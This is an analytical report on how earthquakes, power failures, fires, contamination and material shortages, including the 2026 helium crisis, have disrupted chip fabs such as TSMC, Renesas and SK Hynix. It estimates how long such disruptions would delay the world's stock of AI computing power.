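In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and chip fabs in Austin had to shut down. Samsung had enough warning to secure its machines and wafers first, but still took about six weeks, until the end of March, to return to normal. It later told investors that the shutdown had affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won, roughly $270 million to $360 million.

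NXP, which makes many of the chips used in cars, restarted its two Austin plants after about three and a half weeks. It estimated that it had lost a month of wafer production and $100 million of revenue, when carmakers were already short of chips. The German company Infineon did not expect its Austin fab to regain its earlier output until June, four months after the storm. That delay is plausible if the fab had to replace many wafers in progress, because new ones take about 12 weeks.

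A much shorter power cut had caused a comparable delay in Japan. On 15 June 2019 the power failed for about 13 minutes at Yokkaichi, where Western Digital and Kioxia (then called Toshiba Memory) jointly make flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones and data centres. Western Digital expected the fabs to take until mid-July to return to normal. It estimated its own loss at about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of memory, and expected most of that to reduce the following quarter's supply.

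In early 2022, contaminated material disrupted production at Yokkaichi and at the partners' other site, Kitakami. Western Digital first announced a loss of at least 6.5 exabytes of flash memory, and later recorded $203 million in costs for scrapped and reworked wafers, cleaning and idle capacity. TrendForce expected the shortage to raise flash memory prices by 5 to 10% in the second quarter.

TSMC's worst loss from a bad material came in January 2019, when it found that a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, did not meet its specifications. It had to scrap wafers at Fab 14B. It estimated that this would reduce first-quarter revenue by about $550 million, about 7.5% of the revenue it had forecast, and expected to make up the wafers in the second quarter. The 2016 earthquake postponed a little over 3% of a quarter's revenue, so the photoresist affected more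 than twice as large a share, even though it did not damage the fab or its machines.

A power failure at the gas supplier Linde interrupted production at TSMC's first Arizona fab in late September 2025. The journalist Tim Culpan reported that the fab stopped for several hours and that TSMC scrapped some wafers. TSMC confirmed the supplier's power failure but not any losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*. TSMC has a reason to say little about such events, since it is still trying to convince customers that its new American plants are as reliable as those in Taiwan. The loss was probably small given the length of the stoppage, but nobody outside TSMC can confirm that without a count of wafers.

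### Why some stoppages last days and others months

The table covers the cases with the best figures. A dash means that no production stop applies or that the company gave no clear date.

| Event | Outage | Recovery time | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, earthquake, September 1999 | About 5 days | Over 10 days | 28,000 wafers scrapped, NT$2.8 billion of sales |
| TSMC, earthquake, February 2016 | – | Deliveries up to 50 days late | 90,000 wafers postponed by a quarter |
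| TSMC, photoresist, January 2019 | – | Expected by the next quarter | About $550 million of quarterly revenue |
| Western Digital and Kioxia, power cut, June 2019 | – | About a month | 6 exabytes (Western Digital's share) |
| Samsung, Texas storm, February 2021 | – | About 6 weeks | 71,000 wafers affected |
| NXP, Texas storm, February 2021 | About 3.5 weeks | – | A month of wafer production |
| TSMC, earthquake, April 2024 | Hours | 3 days | NT$3 billion after insurance |
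| TSMC, earthquake, January 2025 | – | A few days | NT$5.3 billion after insurance |
| TSMC, Kumamoto earthquake, July 2026 | 2 to 6 days | 6 days | Limited effect on revenue expected |

An earthquake's strength is a poor predictor of the losses it causes. The January 2025 earthquake released far less energy than the one in April 2024 but cost TSMC nearly twice as much, probably because it struck closer to the fabs. The length of a power cut also doesn't predict the recovery time. TSMC lost full power for about five days in 1999 and was close to normal after ten, whereas the Yokkaichi fabs needed a month to recover from a 13-minute cut.

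The state of the cleanroom and machines after the shock matters more. In April 2024 the power stayed on, so TSMC could begin inspecting its equipment immediately. In Texas, the shock disrupted electricity, water and gas supplies, and the companies had to restore whole plants before they could test individual machines. Samsung had advance warning but still had to do this work.

The rest of the difference comes from scrapped wafers, which take a fab a full cycle time to replace. This is how an earthquake could lead to a 50-day delay in 2016, even though TSMC had expected most of its machines to recover within three days.

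The effect on AI compute also depends on the stopped plant's share of world output. Suppose a plant making a fifth of the world's AI processors lost all its output for six weeks, about as long as Samsung's Austin fab took to recover. The compute stock would fall about eight days behind. If the plant also had to replace every wafer in progress, which would take 14 to 20 weeks, the delay would grow to four to five weeks. None of the companies described here reported losing all its wafers.

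### Whether recovery has become faster

Much of the apparent improvement in TSMC's recovery times since 1999 comes from the power supply. Its fabs took ten days to pass 90% of normal activity in 1999, whereas all of its machines were back after three days in 2024. Full power returned only on the fifth day in 1999, according to Semiconductor Digest, so TSMC needed about five more days to pass 90%. That is about as quick as its 2026 restart in Kumamoto, which took six days in total, with water and power working normally by the day after the earthquake.

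Still, TSMC's protective measures have probably reduced the damage. After the 2016 earthquake, the company braced its ceilings and added stoppers to its storage shelves, Fortune (2024) reports. Tom's Hardware also describes dampers, piles that absorb vibration, and widespread emergency power, and credits them with leaving TSMC practically unaffected by a more recent magnitude 7.0 earthquake. After the April 2024 earthquake, newer plants such as Fab 18 recovered more than 80% of their equipment within 10 hours, compared with just over 70% across the company. Both figures are for the same earthquake, but they don't account for the plants' different distances from it.

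TSMC's losses have also shrunk relative to its revenue. In 1999 the company expected the earthquake to reduce its profit by up to NT$1 billion after insurance, about 15% of average monthly revenue that quarter. The NT$5.3 billion it lost in January 2025 was less than 2% of that month's revenue. Part of the reason is that TSMC now has many more fabs in more places, so a local earthquake affects a smaller share of them.

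## Fires that destroy equipment

In the best-documented cases, fabs that lost machines to a fire or a severe earthquake took a few weeks to three months to restart, and three to seven months to regain their earlier output. Recovery takes longer than it did after TSMC's earthquakes because crews must make the cleanroom dust-free again, then obtain, install and test new machines. The worst of these fires brought down part of a Japanese fab, and nobody began clearing the debris for almost six months.

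### A small fire and a large one

On 19 March 2021 a fire broke out in one building of Renesas's plant at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. According to Renesas's *UPDATE 3* (2021), it burned 600 square metres, about 5% of the cleanroom on that floor, and 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building. The fire did not reach the floor above, but neither floor could make finished chips alone. Engineers later found that the fire had affected another 12 machines. About three-quarters of the wafers in progress were still usable, according to Renesas's *UPDATE 4* (2021).

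Production restarted on 17 April, 29 days after the fire, at just under 10% of capacity. Renesas then aimed for 50% by the end of April and 100% by the end of May (Renesas' *UPDATE 6*, 2021). It had reached 88% by the end of May (Renesas' *UPDATE 9*). The last replacement machine had arrived only on 27 May and still needed setting up. Output returned to its pre-fire level on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, and Renesas expected shipments to follow in about the third week of July (Renesas' *UPDATE 10*, 2021).

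If Renesas met its target for the end of April, the building lost about seven weeks of output. A quarter of the wafers in progress were also ruined, which would add about two weeks given a cycle time of two months. Damage to roughly 4% of the machines therefore led to the loss of about nine weeks of production.

The fire at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, on 4 September 2013 was much larger. It burned 2,500 square metres, and insurers paid $860 million for the damage and lost business, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms Joint Liability of Chengdu ENG*. AFP's *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (2013) reported that the plant made almost a sixth of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, so this fire is the closest precedent for the loss of an HBM plant.

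Accounts of the restart differ. DIGITIMES reported that part of the plant was running again after three days, whereas Kuo (2013), in *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage*, described a month without production. Kuo put monthly capacity at 30,000 wafers in October and 70,000 in November, compared with 130,000 before the fire. In *Major Fire Damages Wear Down SK Hynix's Wafer Plant* (2013), DRAMeXchange had expected the plant to keep at least half of its capacity because its two halves could operate independently, but by Kuo's figures it was running at less than a quarter in October.

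The date of full recovery is also disputed. *SK hynix enjoys record sales, profits* (Kim, 2014) reports that SK Hynix told investors in January 2014 that output had been normal since November. But Kuo expected full capacity only in mid-January, and in February *DRAM Industry Value Grows for Fifth Consecutive Quarter in 4Q13* (Wu, 2014) still described the company as repairing damage. The later dates are more plausible because they come with monthly wafer figures and fit the fall in the company's market share from 28.5% to 23.8% in one quarter. Kuo expected finished chips to reach normal volumes in early March, six months after the fire.

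If Wuxi made nothing for the rest of September and then followed Kuo's figures, including a target of 100,000 wafers for December, it lost about 300,000 wafers. That equals 2.3 months of its own output and about 12 days of world output, before counting any extra production elsewhere.

### When the building fails too

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 did far more damage at Naka than the later fire. Matsuo (2015) writes in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* that walls and ceilings collapsed and the shaking completely or partly destroyed hundreds of precision machines. The plant made about 20% of the world's microcontrollers for cars, the small processors that run functions such as braking and fuel injection.

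Ten days after the earthquake, Renesas expected to need six months to restart mass production at its Naka factory, but it took less than three. The two production lines restarted on 1 and 6 June, according to Renesas (2011). The company then expected supply to return to its earlier level by the end of September with help from other factories. Naka itself reached 90% of its original capacity in September, according to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011).

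Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM), which makes chips for audio equipment, had no such recovery. Evertiq's *Semiconductor fab ravished by fire for more than three days* reported that a fire at AKM's fab in Nobeoka, Japan, on 20 October 2020 took three days to put out and stopped all production. Part of the structure collapsed, and AKM planned to start removing debris from the fifth floor only in mid-April 2021, according to Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant*. In *Fire at AKM plant disrupts semiconductor industry* (2020), the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide expected the fab to reopen in March 2022, 17 months after the fire, but this was little more than a guess because it came five months before the clean-up began.

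AKM told its customers to switch to other products and looked for manufacturers to make its chips. Renesas took on some of the chips at Naka, on a line with spare capacity, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in SemiMedia's *Nikkei* (2021). Two months later a fire struck a different building at Naka, but the line Renesas had offered to AKM kept running.

The table also includes a small fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico in 2000, which did most of its damage by contaminating the cleanroom.

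| Event | What it destroyed | Outage | Recovery time | Supply from other plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips, Albuquerque, March 2000 | Cleanliness of the cleanroom | A week promised | Months | Enough for Nokia, too little for Ericsson |
| Renesas, Naka, March 2011 | Walls, ceilings, hundreds of machines wholly or partly | 12 weeks | Over 6 months, with other plants' help | 10% of Naka's capacity in June, 50% expected by October |
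| SK Hynix, Wuxi, September 2013 | 2,500 m² of the plant | 3 days to a month | 4 to 5 months | Extra DRAM from Korea, no total published |
| AKM, Nobeoka, October 2020 | Fifth floor, part of the structure | 17 months forecast | – | Some chips at Renesas and other makers |
| Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | 600 m², 23 machines affected | 29 days | 97 days | Possible for two-thirds of products |

### What speeds repair

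Outside help shortened both recoveries at Naka. In 2011 carmakers, electronics companies, machine makers and builders sent up to 2,500 people a day, who worked around the clock on many tasks at once. Matsuo credits them with halving the time to restart. Part of the gain may reflect a pessimistic first forecast, which Renesas made before it had fully inspected the cleanrooms. A week later its president, Akao, reported in *Renesas updates on Japanese manufacturing* that the building was safe and that one line's machines had not shifted much, though they had internal damage. In 2021 up to about 1,600 outsiders a day helped, and the cleanroom was working again after three weeks, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021).

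Replacement machines can come from a company's other plants. Kuo reports that SK Hynix moved some to Wuxi from one of its Korean fabs shortly after the fire, and persuaded its suppliers to install new ones in three weeks instead of the usual four to six. Renesas secured 17 of its 23 replacement machines in April 2021. Machine makers had many other customers during that year's chip shortage, so some of those machines had probably been meant for someone else. Renesas could also do without four replacements for the time being, partly because the new machines had more capacity than the old ones.

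Sister plants can take over production as well as supply machines, but they then make less of their other products. SK Hynix's Korean fabs made more DRAM after the Wuxi fire, partly by making less flash memory. Renesas was slower to shift production in 2011. Its other factories and outside manufacturers were supplying only 10% of Naka's earlier capacity in June, three months after the earthquake.

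Even a qualified sister plant needs a full cycle time to deliver. According to SemiMedia, Renesas expected the first replacement chips from its Saijo factory about 90 days after the 2021 fire at Naka. Naka was back at full output a week after that date. The replacements still helped, because Naka's shipments lagged its production by several weeks, but they came too late to ease the shortage in April and May.

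Only stocks and surviving wafers can fill that early gap. In 2011 Akao estimated that finished chips and chips already in assembly would cover about 70% of the orders Naka's customers wanted by the end of May. The building that burned in 2021 held finished stock worth about 2 billion yen. Lost sales were 13 billion yen a month, so the stock would have lasted about five days. Design News observed after the earthquake that most chipmakers let stocks run down when demand is high. Ali Sebt of Renesas told the magazine that chipmakers should keep a healthy inventory even then.

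### Chips that only one plant can make

Toyota used several suppliers for its electronic systems to avoid depending on one, but in 2011 it discovered that they all bought the same microcontrollers from Naka. Honda had the same problem. Toyota's domestic plants stopped completely for two weeks, and Matsuo calculates that the company needed at least three months to recover.

Matsuo gives two reasons why nobody had arranged an alternative. Few chipmakers could meet the carmakers' limit of about one defective chip per million at a low price. The software also depended on the particular chip, and two chips running equivalent programs could respond at different speeds, which matters when a chip controls fuel injection. Customers certified individual production lines, so Renesas could not freely change its machines or process settings. Matsuo cites a view that this certification may have prolonged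 the recovery.

If a fire destroys a machine that its maker no longer sells, the fab must find a used one or qualify a newer one, and its customers may need to approve the replacement. This certification makes the loss a bigger problem than the machine's price suggests. Old fabs face this problem most often. Leading-edge fabs use current models, although they may have only one company to buy them from.

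A quick restart can also leave lasting problems. SK Hynix did not completely rebuild Wuxi's cleanroom, and in December 2013 Kuo thought it uncertain whether the share of good chips would return to its earlier level. If it did not, wafer counts alone would understate the lost output.

After the earthquake, Renesas aimed to be able to restart within a month if another of the same strength struck, according to Matsuo. It also urged customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of chips. The 29-day restart after the 2021 fire met the one-month target, but the fire did far less damage than the earthquake, so it was a weak test of whether Renesas could recover that quickly from another earthquake.

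### How full factories spread a shortage

The Philips fire of March 2000 disrupted chip supplies to Nokia and Ericsson, which together took 40% of the plant's chips, at a time when demand for phones exceeded supply. Staff put the fire out before the fire brigade arrived, according to Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*. Philips promised a delay of no more than a week, but the disruption lasted months, according to a blog history, *Troubles in Ericsson's mobile phone business* (2011). Walker and Wilson write that Nokia had a crisis plan, acted at once and lost no phone production, while the Ericsson technician who received the news did not tell his supervisors until early April. By then Nokia had begun to secure chips elsewhere.

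Nokia may have obtained its replacement chips at other buyers' expense, so its success did not mean that the industry had made up the loss. Likewise, a fire could leave one AI company unharmed while the world's compute stock still ended up smaller than it would otherwise have been.

After the Wuxi fire, computer makers turned to Samsung and Micron, and the average contract price of a common memory module rose by 20%. Wu reports that total DRAM revenue grew by 5% that quarter because higher prices more than made up for the lost output. SK Hynix gained least because it lowered its contract prices to keep customers. Its operating profit fell by a third from the previous quarter, according to *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014).

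During the chip shortage of 2020–2023, factories had much less spare capacity to cover for one another. The AKM fire, the Texas storm and the second Naka shock all came within five months. Renesas calculated that other plants could technically make about two-thirds of the burned building's products, while only Naka could make the rest. Demand was so high that Renesas could not move all of the transferable products at once. By mid-April, it expected outside manufacturers to replace 98% of two months' production of the chips they could make, up from 90% in its March estimate.

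Demand had already filled the factories, so these accidents worsened the shortage rather than causing it, by removing supply that nobody could quickly replace. Carmakers that had prepared did better. The Japan Times (2021) reports that after 2011 Toyota listed 500 priority items that needed a secure supply, including Renesas's chips. Bloomberg Businessweek's *How Toyota's supply chain helped it weather the chip shortage* puts the number of parts at about 1,500 and attributes the company's resilience to that work.

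The market in 2026 is similarly tight. On 28 October, a fire at Episil-Precision in Taiwan stopped lines that make epitaxial wafers, which are silicon wafers with an extra crystal layer. The plant has less than 10% of the company's capacity, and its lines were due to restart within two weeks (Huang (2026), in *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity*). But the day after the fire, Huang (2026) warned in *fire at Episil threatens tight epitaxial wafer supply* that some of these wafers were already scarce because customers had no spare capacity of their own. Another wafer maker, GlobalWafers, took eight weeks to restart part of its Italian plant after a fire in July, slightly ahead of schedule (Chen (2026), in *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*).

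A week after the Episil fire, two workers died in a fire at a Panasonic plant in Taiwan that makes laminates, the base material of circuit boards. The fire could affect around 4% of the world's supply of high-end laminates, which AI servers use, according to Evertiq's *Two dead after Panasonic CCL plant fire* (2026). If nobody could replace that 4% for a month and AI server production fell by the same share, new AI computing power would come into use about a day late.

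### How far the cases apply to leading-edge fabs

None of the four chip plants in the table used EUV lithography. Intel's Fab 28, which makes server processors on a 10 nm process, is closer to the leading edge. An explosion there killed at least one person and shut the fab for two weeks, but the disruption to production would last six months and cost $600 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*. Similarly, Naka restarted production after one month in 2021, but shipments took four months to recover.

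Cleaning a cleanroom and restoring its utilities should take about as long in a new fab as in an old one of the same size, but replacing machines could take much longer in the new fab. Renesas needed ten weeks to obtain everything required for full output, even though several companies could supply the machines for its old process. A leading-edge fab that lost an EUV machine could get a new one only from ASML, which has a queue of buyers.

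TSMC has machines on order for its new fabs, though, and could send some of them to a damaged fab, much as SK Hynix did. In 2026 TSMC was short of cleanroom space for its 3 nm lines rather than machines, and a repaired cleanroom would have space for the diverted ones. The new fabs would then open later, which would move some of the delay from the months after the fire to the following years, when the industry was counting on that capacity to grow.

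Customers could also pay far more for speed. The burned Renesas building earned about $120 million a month. At Nvidia's sales and margins in the quarter to January 2026, holding up a tenth of its sales would delay about $390 million of gross profit every week. That much money would pay for many engineers and persuade other buyers to give up their places in the queue, but it could not shorten a wafer's cycle time or quickly produce a machine that ASML had not yet built.

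Leading-edge wafers take longer to make, so a plant loses more output when they are ruined. Losing a quarter of the wafers in progress would set a leading-edge plant back 3.5 to 5 weeks of output, compared with about two at Naka. If a plant making a fifth of the world's AI processors recovered as Naka did in 2021, apart from this larger wafer loss, it would lose 10 to 12 weeks of output, and the compute stock would fall 15 to 17 days behind. If the plant then ran at half its output for another three months because machines were missing, the delay would grow by about nine days.

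A fire as destructive as AKM's would cause a longer delay. Losing a fifth of AI processor output for 17 months would set the compute stock back about two months. A year later, the delay would shrink to less than a month if the rest of the industry kept growing as planned. Two months is close to the upper limit for one plant of that size, because its share of world output would fall as other fabs opened.

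The Wuxi fire is the better guide for memory. If a plant making a quarter of the world's HBM lost the same 2.3 months of output, the compute stock would be delayed by about two and a half weeks. In June 2026, two small fires broke out within 11 days at SK Hynix's site in Cheongju, South Korea, where it makes HBM. Thousands of workers evacuated each time. The company said the first fire had not interrupted production (龙, *突发！SK海力士清州工厂再度起火，3600人紧急疏散*) and that its equipment was running normally after the second (每日经济新闻, *SK海力士核心厂区发生火灾，逾4000名员工被紧急疏散*, 2026).

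Output lost in a larger fire there would be harder to replace than the output lost at Wuxi. In 2013 SK Hynix could switch flash memory lines to DRAM. In June 2026 it warned that building new fabs faster would still not meet the projected demand for AI memory (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). It could still switch ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but they would then produce far fewer bits.

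## Shortages of gases, chemicals and quartz

A shortage of a material doesn't damage a fab's machines or unfinished wafers, and production can continue until stocks run out. Six times since 1993, chipmakers have lost, or feared losing, much of their supply of a gas, chemical or mineral. Prices often jumped, but there is no good evidence that any of these episodes noticeably reduced global chip output.

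The most recent shortage, of helium, is also the hardest test. In March 2026 the Iran war cut off supplies from Qatar, which produced about 30% of the world's helium. The most advanced fabs had no spare capacity at the time to make up lost wafers later.

### How long a stock lasts

When a supplier fails, a fab first draws on its own stock and on deliveries already on the way. The material's price rises, and buyers who can't afford it stop buying, which leaves more for the others. Meanwhile the fab recycles more of what it uses and looks for other suppliers or for a substitute, which it must qualify. Output falls only if the stock runs out before these measures make up for the lost supply.

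Suppose that a fab has enough of a material for B days of normal use and loses a share s of its deliveries. Other suppliers replace a share q of its normal purchases, and extra recycling makes a further share r unnecessary. The stock then lasts

N = B/(s − q − r)

days. If q and r together are at least as large as s, it never runs out. If it does run out, the fab receives 1 − s + q of its normal purchases but needs 1 − r, so its output falls by (s − q − r)/(1 − r).

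For example, suppose a fab has 60 days of stock and loses 60% of its deliveries. If new suppliers and recycling equipment take 45 days to arrange, the fab will have used 27 days of stock by then and will have 33 left.

| Response from day 45 | Remaining gap | Days until output falls | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100 | 60% |
| Recycling saves 20% | 40% | 128 | 50% |
| Other suppliers replace 25% | 35% | 139 | 35% |
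| Both | 15% | 265 | 19% |
| Both, but suppliers replace 40% | 0% | Never | None |

Recycling alone adds 28 days and new suppliers alone add 39, but together they add 165, because each further saving adds more time as the gap between supply and demand shrinks.

Even when these measures fall short, the damage can be modest. If this fab made a fifth of the world's AI chips and ran 19% below normal for three months, the compute stock would fall three to four days behind. The fab could also see the shortage coming and start fewer wafers to avoid scrapping those in progress. Fabs get no such warning of a faulty material. Bad photoresist in 2019 cost TSMC more revenue in one quarter than any chipmaker has reported losing to the shortages described here.

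### Helium from March to May 2026

Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching and to detect leaks. Helium is a by-product of natural gas processing, so a plant that stops producing liquefied natural gas (LNG) stops producing helium too. Fortune (2026) reported that Qatar's state energy company halted LNG production on 2 March because of Iranian drone attacks and declared force majeure two days later, which suspended deliveries to customers. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf.

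More strikes on 18 and 19 March caused damage that the company expected to take years to repair. Fortune reported that this damage would cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14%, or about 4% of world supply. The rest of the loss came from undamaged plants that had stopped and ships that could not leave, so it could end much sooner.

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all relied on Qatar for helium, though the extent of Taiwan's reliance is unclear. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88% in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) cites a Taiwanese report that only about 30% of the island's helium came from Qatar. The first figure covers all rare gases and the second includes domestic sources, so they are not directly comparable. South Korea got 64.7% of its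 helium from Qatar, according to TrendForce, and Japan got nearly 40%.

Helium spot prices rose within days and had doubled by the second week of March, according to the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth, quoted in Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*. Analysts cited by TrendForce warned that helium could reach $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, up from about $500 before the war. Some chipmakers were considering which production lines to stop if they ran low on helium, perhaps as early as the end of April, according to The Stack's *China's chipmakers are reportedly in triage mode*.

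Japanese buyers found other supplies very quickly. In March 2026, imports from Qatar were 81% lower than a year earlier, but a surge in American deliveries raised total helium imports by 39%, according to *Japan's helium imports from Qatar drop as war chokes supply* (Yoshida and Stapczynski, 2026). If Qatar provided its usual 40% of Japan's imports in March 2025, deliveries from all other countries more than doubled over the year. Japan was importing more than it normally used, so some buyers were probably building up stocks.

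The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix held four to six months of helium, a supplier told Reuters in a report reposted by climateerinvest as *Helium stocks of South Korea's chipmakers to last until June, sources say* (2026). They were still paying extra for more, mainly from the United States, and a South Korean official said that securing the gas mattered more than its price. TSMC had a little over two months' stock, according to TrendForce.

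The shortage was probably worst in April, when Russia restricted its own helium exports. Together, the two disruptions temporarily cut off about half of world supply, according to Gasworld's *Supply chain lessons from helium's latest shock*. Distributors told some customers that they would get only half of their normal amount, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026). Kornbluth told Axios that other sources could eventually replace more than half of the lost supply, but that the special shipping containers first had to reach them. Liquid helium slowly evaporates on the way, and suppliers have roughly 45 days to deliver it, according to a news report quoted on skybrian-links.

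Taiwan's semiconductor association said in April that its members had begun to face shortages by the third week of the war, according to Bruyas (2026) of the broadcaster TVBS. The association reported no lost production. It was also asking the government to stockpile helium and natural gas, so it had reason to stress the danger.

By May, ten weeks into the war, the helium shortage still had no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production, according to Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* for the research firm TechInsights. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker that mainly uses older processes, expected the shortage to lower its profit margin by about half a percentage point each quarter for the rest of 2026.

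### From June to November

In June, a source told Reuters that Qatar's undamaged plants could be back at full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). TSMC said it expected no significant impact from supply disruptions. But Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, announced price increases averaging more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

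The recovery then stalled. On 7 July an LNG tanker was hit in the strait, and no other Qatari cargo got through until the end of the month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risks in the Middle East to ease quickly. China imports much of its own helium, so the ban probably removed far less gas from the world market than the halt in Qatar had.

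Customs data show that by mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). At the end of the month, chipmakers in all three countries had avoided broad disruptions to production, according to DIGITIMES's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026).

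Ship-tracking data showed no LNG tankers linked to Qatar passing through the Strait of Hormuz in August, though some may have sailed with their transponders off. Traffic began to recover in September, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026). By 10 November, tankers were loading about half as much LNG in Qatar as before the war, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). If helium exports had recovered to the same extent, about 15% of world supply would still have been missing. This estimate is rough because helium travels in separate containers.

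In early November, Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor who uses helium and follows the market, said she had heard of no companies closing plants. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor said one of its three helium suppliers was restricting deliveries, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Hayes does not work in the chip industry, and a fab could reduce output without closing. Production figures are stronger evidence than her account. TSMC's 3 and 5 nm lines ran at full capacity in the second quarter, when the helium shortage was at its worst.

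In April, the Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* warned of "meaningful constraints" on chipmaking if the disruption lasted through the summer. It did last that long, but any constraints in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan were too small for outsiders to see.

There is less evidence about China. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* judged Chinese fabs to be worse placed than their rivals. It reported that China had no state helium reserve when the war began and that the price of the purest grade there rose 110% within weeks. China was still importing large amounts of helium in late August (Li 2026, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*, DIGITIMES). A Chinese fab might have cut output without announcing it, but this would have had little effect on the world's AI computing power, because most AI chips come from TSMC.

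### Who went without helium

Chipmakers use only 21 to 25% of the world's helium, and they can pay far more for it than most other buyers. Helium costs roughly $10 per advanced wafer, according to *What helium reveals about the next chip shortage* (Nguyen, 2026), written for the software company Kinaxis. If the price quadrupled, as the most pessimistic analysts feared, a wafer would cost $30 more to make. A leading-edge wafer sells for well over $10,000, so a chipmaker would readily pay the extra $30.

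In Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the ratings agency Moody's thinks the fabs kept running mainly because chipmakers could outbid other helium users. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* made the same argument in April 2026. AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers in a similar way, but chipmakers have more room to outbid others because other users take at least three-quarters of the helium.

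Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* puts the loss at 27 to 30% of world supply. Suppose supply equaled demand before the war, and chipmakers used a quarter of the total and continued to get that full amount after the loss. A 30% loss would then leave everyone else with 40% less, unless suppliers drew on stored gas.

The gas company Air Products told Petroni and Orru that it had kept customers supplied with helium from its underground storage cavern in Beaumont, Texas. According to Quinn-Barabanov, existing caverns held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. In 2025 Linde opened another cavern in Beaumont that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic metres).

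University laboratories had much lower priority. Some suppliers halved the laboratories' allotments, and laboratories in Japan without equipment to recover helium increasingly had to shut down instruments, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026). Linde told a medical imaging research centre in Boston that it could not provide any liquid helium for the time being, but told Petroni and Orru that it was largely insulated from the disruption. Both statements can be true, because a supplier that protects its largest customers has less left for small ones.

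Recycling helped some chipmakers more than others. TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. A fab that raised its recovery rate from 80% to 90% would halve its purchases, because it would have to replace a tenth of its helium instead of a fifth. Samsung had a recovery system on only some of its lines. TrendForce cites an estimate that extending it to all of them would reduce Samsung's total use by 18.6%.

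### Other materials from the Gulf

The war also affected materials that attracted less attention. Middle Eastern exports of naphtha, an oil product used to make many chemical raw materials, fell markedly in April, according to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026). *CO2 Shortage Threatens Advanced Semiconductor Supply as South Korean Refineries Slash Output* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in July that South Korean refineries had received less crude oil and cut production, which left chipmakers short of the high-purity carbon dioxide that comes from refining.

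South Korea's government reviewed more than a dozen chipmaking materials and types of equipment for dependence on the Middle East, according to IBS Electronics' *Taiwan chip industry urges helium and natural gas stockpiles*. Taiwan was worried about its electricity supply, because it got over 38% of its natural gas from the region before the war and burns much of that gas to generate power. A natural gas shortage could therefore have affected even fabs with plenty of helium.

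Oxford Economics warned that a single missing input could stop a whole production line. The helium supply does not show how well fabs could cope with several shortages at once. The formula applies to each material separately, and a fab must cut output when the first one runs out.

### Five earlier shortages

The table compares what buyers or analysts feared in each case with the effect on chip output.

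| Shortage | Feared loss | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging resin, 1993 | More than half of world supply | World chip sales rose 29% that year |
| Neon, 2014 | Much of Ukraine's supply | Large price rise, no reported stoppage |
| Japanese chemicals, 2019 | Stoppages at Samsung and SK Hynix within months | No reported stoppage |
| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | Large price rise, no reported stoppage |
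| Spruce Pine quartz, 2024 | Most of the world's purest quartz, perhaps for months | Mining resumed after about two weeks, no reported stoppage |
| Helium, 2026 | About 30% of world supply, stopped lines by the end of April | Higher costs, no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan |

In July 1993 an explosion and fire wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that made about 60% of the world's supply of a resin used in the plastic casing of chips. Traders rushed to buy memory chips, and spot prices roughly doubled within weeks. But packaging companies had stocks of resin and other resin makers raised their output, so the resin shortage affected chip production less than the fear of a chip shortage affected prices.

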